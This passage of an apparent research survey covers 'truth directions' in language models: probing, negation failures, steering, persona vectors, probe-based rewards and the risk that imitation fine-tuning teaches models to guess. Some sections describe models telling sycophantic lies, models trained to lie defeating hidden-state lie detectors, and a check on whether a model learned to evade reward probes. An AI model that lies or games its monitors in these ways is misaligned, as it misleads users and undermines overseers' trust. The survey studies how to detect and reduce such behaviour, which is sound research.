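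Probes trained on labeled statements can fail when statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network rather than a single direction, on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested it on scientific facts. It classified 81 to 83 percent correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell below chance, to between 37 and 41 percent. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 percent.

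A probe could behave like this if it detected that "earth" and "sun" are closely associated rather than that the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark discuss close association as such a feature, which correlates with truth in "The city of Paris is in France" and with falsehood in its negation. Training on sentences together with their opposites should cancel out these correlations, and it improved transfer in their experiments with Llama 2 models. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites correctly classified over 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

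Similar wording does not explain that transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the comparisons and tested it on the Spanish statements, where it scored 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the probes. The probes did worse when trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested only on "smaller than" ones. In that test, the word classifier scored 0, exactly backwards. The probe scored 0.55 on the larger model but only 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model, where it had mostly learned which number was bigger.

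Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled false statement, and added the direction to the hidden states at the end of that statement. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70, although it classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance. A direction's effect on the model's verdict is therefore weak evidence that it represents truth.

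Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements in these experiments, so they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". This is a serious problem for truth-oriented fine-tuning, because a direction for common beliefs would favour the answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck over the answer that it leaves broken glass. Researchers would need statements on which experts and the public disagree to separate the two, and these could also help identify a direction for the writer's knowledge.

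### Two directions, and the layer where they meet

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with a second direction. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

*h* ≈ μ + τ*t*_G + τ*p**t*_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

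For affirmative sentences, the difference between true and false is 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), so a probe trained only on them learns the sum *t*_G + *t*_P. For negated sentences, the difference is 2(*t*_G − *t*_P). The probe's score for that difference is proportional to

(*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = |*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|².

If *t*_P is longer, the score is negative and the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences makes it possible to separate the two directions and keep *t*_G. A classifier built this way distinguished simple true statements from simple false ones with 94 percent accuracy. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in Gemma and in two generations of Llama.

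Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model, and the result depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about a third. The general direction dominated in later layers. The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage of the computation in which the model is still processing how "not" affects the sentence.

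Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder without requiring any new facts. Probes worked almost perfectly on statements about the locations of one or two cities, but much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version of that sentence scored 0.57 on the five-city version, although one trained on five-city sentences scored 0.82. Probes also did well on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 and poorly on expressions with three operations. These probes seem to detect facts that the model has retrieved, and they become unreliable when the model has to calculate. However, the models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models.

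### Five kinds of truth

By 2025, some studies had found truth directions that worked across many topics, while others had found that each task had its own. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right because a model contains general and specialised directions at once. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
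- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements, and the ethical set has 4,000. For the first four, Ying and colleagues presented each statement as an assistant's answer to a request for a fact. They averaged the hidden states over the answer and trained probes by logistic regression. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model.

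They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science question to find its preferred answer, asked again on behalf of an invented expert who favoured a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. In the matching honest cases, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe has to detect whether its answer contradicts the earlier one. For the second kind, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies, because they broke the user's expectation.

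The probes scored above 0.95 when tested on the same kind of truth or lie they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. The labels are reversed in the dishonest-person set, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 there. A score near the middle suggests that the role also disturbed the signal for literal truth.

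Probes trained on real-world facts ranked statements that are correct within a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", above false ones about the same story. The direction therefore does not simply separate reality from invention, and using it need not penalise all fiction. But the experiment used short claims about well-known stories, presented as facts, and did not include new stories or characters who lie.

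When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it performed about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. A general direction therefore existed, although training on any single set had not found it. The training data included both kinds of lie, so the result does not show that the probe would detect a new kind.

Two later studies of lie detection give reason to doubt that it would. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and more varied training data did not help. These detectors are whole models rather than linear probes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a test of four detectors, two of them probes on hidden states, on 31 models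 with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, but the probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

### Predicting where a probe will work

Researchers often compare two probe directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This can mislead, because hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues worked with hidden states of 8,192 numbers, in which fewer than 100 dimensions carried most of the variation. They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

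similarity = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / √(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A × *w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B).

The two-dimensional probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, their similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes differ only in the second dimension, where the hidden states vary little, so they will classify most statements the same way.

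Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. Reports of nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks are therefore weaker evidence against a shared direction than they seem. A practical limit of the measure is that it requires labelled examples of the new kind of statement to train a probe on.

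To show that general and specialised directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the hidden states and repeated the process. The first direction was 85 to 100 percent accurate on every dataset. After removing what the datasets shared, they could still find directions that worked well for one kind of truth but hardly better than chance for the rest.

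Post-training changes these relations. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the post-trained versions they scored 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, but the change in geometry may not have caused the change in behaviour. In Qwen models the separation appeared only with a more strongly regularised probe. Fine-tuning a model towards truth may also change what a probe measures, so it is worth testing the probe again afterwards.

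A direction that classifies well may not also steer well. Ying and colleagues tested steering on the eight-billion-parameter model with 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in log *P*(correct) − log *P*(wrong). Directions specific to one kind of truth or dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7 percent.

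Both effects were small, and they were smallest where the model had favoured the wrong answer, which is where help would matter most. The specific directions mainly increased the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The much larger effects in Marks and Tegmark's experiment are probably partly due to the task. Their model judged a statement it had just read, whereas this one had to favour one answer over another.

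### How context turns the direction

An assistant usually processes a statement alongside instructions, earlier messages and often retrieved documents, all of which can change a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the best probe direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, but probes trained on simple sums then transferred better to facts about cities. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), probes also responded to context that was irrelevant to whether a statement was true.

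Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context rotates the truth direction at each layer of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant document, and recorded the hidden state just before it began its answer. For each condition, they subtracted the state for the false response from the state for the true one to get a "truth vector", then calculated the angle between the two vectors. The vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle either stayed about the same or grew again. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than documents that agreed with it. Context also generally made the vector longer, which means the hidden states for true and false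 responses were further apart.

These angles provide less information about truth than the name suggests, because swapping every true and false label would reverse both vectors for a statement and leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how a document changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That still matters for steering, because a vector calculated without context may point the wrong way once the prompt contains a document.

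### A truth axis from unlabelled pairs

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, asked how much of the truth signal lies along a single direction that can be found with almost no labels. He used pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted the model's hidden state for one sentence from its hidden state for the other. The truth axis is the unit vector *v* that maximises Σ(*d*ᵢ·*v*)², where *d*ᵢ is the difference for pair *i*. Because the terms are squared, the order of subtraction doesn't affect the result, so finding the axis doesn't require knowing which sentence is true. One more bit of information is needed to determine which end of the axis means "true". Someone must also write the pairs so that exactly one sentence in each is true.

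On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the axis scored 0.938 on 45 pairs about well-known facts, and a full logistic probe scored 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes obscure facts, they scored 0.792 and 0.854. Mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA lowered the axis's score to 0.638 but the probe's only to 0.841, so a single direction works much less well on varied material. The axis also had the known weakness with negation. When fitted to affirmative sentences, it scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction calculated with the method Bürger and colleagues propose scored 0.954 on the negated sentences.

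Across 14 small models from six families, the axis scored between 0.616 and 0.876 on CounterFact. Vicidomini also had each model complete 200 CounterFact facts, and the models got between 26 and 42 percent right. He concludes that within each family, the gap between the axis and the full probe shrinks as the model completes more facts correctly. His figures support this for the two Llama 3.2 models but not in general. The gap was 0.057 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.062 for the second smallest, which completed more facts correctly. The post-trained Gemma model completed slightly fewer facts correctly than its base version, yet its gap was 0.007 instead of 0.098.

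Among the Qwen, Llama 3.2 and Granite models, those that had learned more facts generally had an axis that separated true from false statements more accurately. We would expect this if the hidden states for true and false statements overlap when the model hasn't learned the fact. The distance between the two groups of states might then indicate whether the model has learned the material. But that distance is measured over a whole set of statements, so deciding whether an assistant should answer a particular question requires a separate signal for that question.

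### Whether the model knows the answer

The most direct evidence of such a signal comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025), which used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 models, some features were active for names of entities, such as athletes and films, that the model could recall facts about, and others for names it did not recognise. Steering with these features made the chat model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training had apparently connected refusal to a mechanism that was already there.

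A model that recognises a name may still lack the answer to the question. It may have learned a great deal about a footballer but not where he went to school, and a feature that responds to his name could make it more likely to guess. A signal for when to abstain would have to depend on the particular fact in question.

Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on models' own answers and found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself, such as the name of the city in a longer sentence. Probing the hidden states at those tokens made errors easier to detect, but probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others. In some cases a probe could identify the correct answer from the hidden states even though the model consistently wrote a wrong one.

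Gekhman and colleagues defined this hidden knowledge precisely in their 2025 paper *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, score every answer, and calculate the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones. If the model's output probabilities rank the correct answer above only one of the incorrect ones, the model's external knowledge of the fact is 0.25. If a probe on the hidden states ranks it above all four, the model's internal knowledge is 1. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the external one.

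In three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40 percent on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, for models as for people taking a multiple-choice exam, so the probe's success does not mean that the model could have written the answer by being more honest.

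The finding complicates the plan to train a simulated author who knows exactly what the model knows. Asking each question many times and checking the answers would classify these facts as unknown, so training would teach the model to say "I don't know" about them. A probe would classify them as known, but fine-tuning would then have to teach the model to produce correct answers it could previously only recognise.

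## Steering along a direction and training it into the weights

A direction that separates true statements from false ones is useful for fine-tuning only if moving the hidden state along it also changes what the model writes. In chess, steering with Karvonen's skill vector multiplied one model's win rate from scrambled boards by 2.6. But on factual questions, Ying and colleagues found that steering along a general truth direction slightly favoured the wrong answers. The effect depends a lot on how researchers choose the direction and why the model was about to be wrong.

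### The steering operation

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the hidden state *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*.

Here *h* is the list of numbers at one token, ‖*h*‖ is its length, *w* is a direction scaled to length one, and *a* is the strength of the push. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a push of strength 0.1 along *w* = (1, 0) gives (3.5, 4). The software repeats this at every token of the answer.

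This version of the formula comes from *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026). Other studies omit the factor ‖*h*‖ or replace it with a different measure of scale. A scale factor helps when comparing models, because hidden states in the layers Sadeghi and Becker used had a length of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. Even after this correction, Gemma needed a strength ten times smaller than the others.

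### Inference-time intervention

Steering for truthfulness goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Inference is the stage at which a trained model answers questions. On TruthfulQA, a probe identified right answers about 40 percentage points more often than LLaMA-7B wrote them, and Li and colleagues wanted to close that gap.

They worked on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers. The probe on the best head reached 83 percent accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. They then steered only the 48 best heads, moving each head's output along its truthful direction by 15 times the output's usual variation in that direction.

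Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 33 to 67 percent for Alpaca and from 56 to 89 percent for Vicuna, two early chat models built on LLaMA. Some of the gain came from the models saying less. Li and colleagues' main score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, rose from 51.5 to 74.0 percent for Vicuna. Dividing by the truthful share shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent. As the steering got stronger, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rose at first and then fell.

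Fluency also declined. On ordinary web text, Vicuna's average penalty per token rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before. LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent, perhaps because the exam's questions resemble those used to find the directions. Li and colleagues did not measure the variety of the models' outputs.

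Putting worked examples in the prompt, a simpler method, worked better than steering when each method could use only 5 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. The examples raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5 to 49.5 percent, while steering raised it to 43.5. Supervised fine-tuning, mixed with further training on web text, raised it to 36.1. The fine-tuned model gave nearly as many truthful answers as the steered model, and its predictions on web text barely changed, but more of its answers were uninformative.

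In *LITO*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama2-Chat-7B at five strengths and found that the strength needed for a correct answer varied by question. No strength produced the correct answer to "What flag is red and has a gold star?" Their system therefore generates an answer at all five strengths and uses a small network to predict from the hidden states which answers are correct. It returns the most confident of those, or "I have no comment" if it predicts that none are correct. On real search queries, this raised the model's score from 29.2 to 38.8, compared with 31.7 for the best single strength.

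That score is the geometric mean of the share of responses that are truthful and the share that are correct. Refusals count as truthful, so a model can score higher by declining more questions, even if it answers fewer correctly. For example, a model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and the rest wrongly scores 30. If it answered 25 correctly, declined 35 and got the rest wrong, it would score about 39.

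### Why the best probe steers badly

Li and colleagues compared several directions and found that the difference of means steered better than the probe's own weights, with combined scores of 42.3 and 34.8 percent. Sadeghi and Becker asked where between those two kinds of direction each use works best. They computed a whole family of directions,

*w*_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix, as before, and *I* is the identity matrix. The number λ controls how far the formula ignores variation within the classes. In the earlier example of two-number hidden states, where truth changes the first number and formal wording changes both, λ close to 0 gives (1, −1), the better classifier. A λ of 4 gives (2, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0), the difference of means.

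Any direction looks more effective if one pushes harder along it. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker fixed the side effect instead of the strength. They measured it on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences as the average KL divergence,

*K* = average of Σ *p*₀(*v*) log [*p*₀(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)],

where *p*₀ and *p*ₛ are the probabilities of each possible next token *v* without and with steering. *K* is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. They compared directions at a *K* of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of 0.002 is like shifting an even choice between two words from 50 to about 53 percent, so these pushes were light. On its own sample of web text, the intervention by Li and colleagues produced divergences of 0.6 for Alpaca and 1.4 for Vicuna.

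Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and review sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered most strongly, however, lay much closer to the difference of means. This separation between the best probing and steering directions held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and it persisted when they varied the permitted side effect from a quarter to four times its original value. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference of means steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means, though this gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts.

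Steering along the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true over false answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as steering along the difference of means did. As in the example with formal wording, the best probe direction also affects things unrelated to truth, so high probe accuracy is a poor reason to choose a direction for steering. The experiment measured only shifts in preference between given answers, which may not change the answer the model writes.

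### Turning knowledge up

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward "unknown" on 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with an answer sampled from its probabilities, and it could reply "I don't know". The direction ran from the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly at least once to the average for questions it never answered correctly.

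They counted a wrong answer as an uncertain error if no attempt was correct and at most two of the five random answers repeated it. If at least four repeated it, they counted it as a confident error. The table gives the rise in abstention, in percentage points.

| Answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident error | +5 | +4 | +2 |
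| Correct | +7 | +3 | +1 |

For Gemma, this means steering removed roughly 70 wrong answers of these two kinds and lost five correct ones. Steering along random directions with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points. Steering only on questions that a probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers in Llama and Qwen, but also reduced the gain.

Steering rarely produced a correct answer. Sadeghi and Becker tested it on questions where the model's main answer was wrong but one of its randomly sampled answers was right, which showed that the model could produce the correct answer. Steering corrected 11 percent of these in Llama and 3 percent in each of the other models, and steering in random directions did about as well. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but they provide no evidence that steering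 helped the models retrieve facts.

Pushing the other way, toward "known", does not look promising either. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering a model to treat an unfamiliar name as familiar made it invent details. Steering toward knowledge can therefore help only by promoting a better answer that the model already has, as it did in chess. If the model never learned an obscure date, steering can at best make it say "I don't know". This makes the model more truthful but not more knowledgeable, and most of the confident errors remain.

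Even the label "unknown" may overstate what the direction captures. The model had declined to answer between 68 and 92 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, so the direction mainly separates questions the model refuses from questions it gets right. Pushing along it may strengthen the model's tendency to refuse as much as its recognition that it doesn't know the answer.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

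Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, he subtracted Llama 2-7B-Chat's hidden state for the answer without the target behaviour from its hidden state for the answer with it. He then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. This average can hide variation between questions. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their mean.

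Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their mean is (1, 0), which is close to both. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same mean, but each lies about 72 degrees away from it. In this second case, adding (1, 0) reproduces only a small part of the difference between the answers to either question.

Reliability was also higher when the two groups of hidden states overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun tried seven types of training prompt with different wording. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that a straight line is too simple a description of many behaviours.

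His questions did not test factual accuracy, but the same problem may affect truth directions. When Sadeghi and Becker used the difference of means to find truth and sentiment directions, the AUROC was as low as 0.60, so the two groups overlapped heavily along at least one of those directions.

### Making a direction permanent

The easiest way to make steering permanent is to edit the weights directly, without training. Li and colleagues add the same vector at every token, so one can build it into the constants that a layer adds to its output. The edited model behaves exactly like the steered one, and the steering affects all its output, including fiction and copy-editing.

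Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, instead trained an honesty vector into Llama-2-13b-chat. He found the vector by contrasting correct answers given by an "always honest" character with wrong answers given by a dishonest one. The loss that training minimised had two parts:

- 0.5 × (1 − cos(*h*, *v*)) / 2, which is 0 when the hidden state *h* points along the honesty vector *v* and 0.5 when it points the opposite way
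- the usual penalty, −log *p*, for the correct answer token, with a lower weight

The second part keeps the model's language from falling apart while the first moves its hidden states.

On two-choice questions about common misconceptions, the tuned model did significantly better than the original, whereas steering at inference had little effect. Ackerman also gave the models 20 open questions about moral dilemmas and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the more honest reply. It chose the tuned model's reply on 65 percent of the questions and the original's on 15 percent. A model trained on the answer tokens alone tied with the original at 30 percent each, so training the hidden state seems to have generalized better from simple facts to open conversation. Steering did nearly as well as tuning on the moral dilemmas, and with so few questions the difference was not significant. The tuned model also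 seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

Honesty tuning pushes every hidden state the same way. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, made the direction of the push depend on whether the model knows the answer. They asked each question ten times and labelled it known if at least seven answers were correct and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then computed a target for the hidden state at the end of each question:

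- known question: *t* = *h* + α(μ_known − μ_unknown)
- unknown question: *t* = *h* + α(μ_unknown − μ_known)

Training adjusted one layer to minimise the squared distance between its output and these targets. Afterwards, the layer's own output steered the model toward answering known questions and refusing unknown ones.

On new questions from PopQA, the trained model attempted 23 percent of the unknown questions, down from 74 percent. Its accuracy on known questions fell from 91 to 84 percent. On a second set of trivia questions, attempts at unknown questions fell from 51 to 32 percent and accuracy on known ones fell from 96 to 90 percent. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training gave similar results on PopQA but generally needed about 20 times as many examples, so the main advantage of training on the direction was that it needed less data. Because the method labels questions by asking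 them repeatedly, it also has the problem with hidden knowledge.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. To find one, researchers have a model answer the same questions with a prompt that encourages the trait and with one that discourages it. Another model checks that the answers are coherent and show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of answers.

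These vectors appear long before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four of them in checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although humour developed much later than malice. Early vectors still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3. This supports Demski's assumption that pretraining creates the authors from which post-training selects. The four traits did not include hallucination or expertise, so the paper doesn't show when a direction for a knowledgeable author would form.

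In preventative steering, developers use persona vectors to add an unwanted trait on purpose during fine-tuning. Suppose the training data would move the hidden state three units toward hallucination. If software already adds those three units during training, the weights don't need to change to produce them. When the software stops adding them, the model should return to its earlier behaviour.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from 6 to 93 percent but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering, which adds the hallucination vector during training, kept hallucination at its original level and reached 79 percent accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector at inference, after ordinary fine-tuning,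 achieved the same level of hallucination but reduced accuracy to 37 percent. It also substantially lowered the model's MMLU score, which preventative steering preserved.

Results were weaker in an independent test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data designed to induce hallucination. Without steering, hallucination scores reached at least 89 percent, and even at the highest steering strength they stayed at 70 percent or more. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap, since Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them and trained on true facts.

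Tang and colleagues also found that steering had a large side effect. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell from 61 to 22 percent for the Llama model, and from 72 and 91 percent to below 7 percent for two Qwen models. Steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Much of the drop probably came from reversing damage done by the fine-tuning data, which had made the models more compliant. This side effect was welcome here, but it suggests that the hallucination vector also affects other behavior.

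### Rewards read from probes

A probe can also serve as the grader in reinforcement learning. The model can then find its own way of writing answers that the probe rates as true, but it may learn to score well without becoming more accurate.

In his Cambridge thesis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) tried this both with probes trained on labelled data and with probes trained without labels, the kind Burns and colleagues had proposed. His experiments with GPT-2 XL failed, but those with Vicuna improved accuracy on the target questions without lowering performance on general language tasks. He defined truthfulness narrowly, as accuracy on chosen sets of two-answer questions, and did not measure the variety of the models' outputs.

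*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds factual claims in the text and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The probes were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked claims by web search, so the reward ultimately depends on outside evidence. Using probes instead of Gemini during training cut the estimated cost of rewards from $344,000 to $3,800.

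The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its first draft. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful in what followed. The other 13 came from repairing the claims themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 proposed repairs each time, which adds computation whenever the model answers. It caught 56 percent of hallucinations and mishandled 42 percent of those it caught.

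To make the reward probes harder to evade, Prasad and colleagues ran them on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could affect its scores only by changing its text. When they later ran the probes on the trained model's own hidden states, the probes still chose equally good repairs, so there was no sign that the model had learned to evade them in 360 training steps. Without the inserted repairs, its answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not become more accurate by saying less.

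### Costs in general skill and variety

The trained-in methods generally did little harm to standard scores.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty tuning (Ackerman) | not measured | predictions on Wikipedia text about as good as before |
| Separate targets for known and unknown questions (Yang and colleagues) | 68.0 before, 68.0 after | conversation score rose from 7.4 to 7.6 out of 10 |
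| Steering during training (Tang and colleagues) | varied by at most 2.1 points with strength | coherence unchanged or slightly higher |
| Rewards from probes (Prasad and colleagues) | 69.2 before, 67.2 after | a judge preferred the trained model's answers 50.9 percent of the time |

None of these studies counted distinct answers to an open prompt or tested whether the model could still write as different authors. MMLU can miss large changes in behaviour, such as the shift in refusals under preventative steering. The only hint about fiction comes from Ackerman's informal observations that his honesty-tuned model responded with "compulsive earnestness" in situations that called for a small white lie. Such a model might also struggle to write a character who lies, but he did not test this.

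## Why teaching facts by imitation can make a model less accurate

Training a model to imitate correct answers is the most obvious way to make it more accurate, but it can make the model less accurate when those answers contain facts it never learned. Joshi and colleagues made a model much more truthful by training it on correct replies to common misconceptions, but its pretraining data had probably included the correct replies alongside the wrong ones.

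### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained this problem in a 2023 talk by comparing a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to look it up. Suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph doesn't contain the answer, *Solo*. The model has nothing to look up, so training on the correct answer teaches it to guess a plausible title.

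Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument in more detail. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise it, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalise from the example, as developers hope it will from any example, and learn to make things up. Developers can't easily remove such examples because they don't know what the model knows. Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers has the same drawback, since the two models know different facts. The weaker model may learn to make up answers when it lacks the stronger one's knowledge, and to decline questions that it could answer but the stronger one couldn't.

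Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already described the problem in terms of probability. Suppose a human expert writes an answer *x* using some information *h* that the model lacks. The best imitation of the expert follows

*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*),

where the sum runs over everything *h* might be. Sampling an answer from this formula is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, according to the model's own guesses, and then writing as confidently as if the model had observed it. A model that imitates an oracle counting hidden fingers does exactly this.

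Readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's weights, so it could add *Solo* to the graph just as pretraining added every other fact. To settle this, researchers had to find out, before fine-tuning a model, which facts were new to it.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

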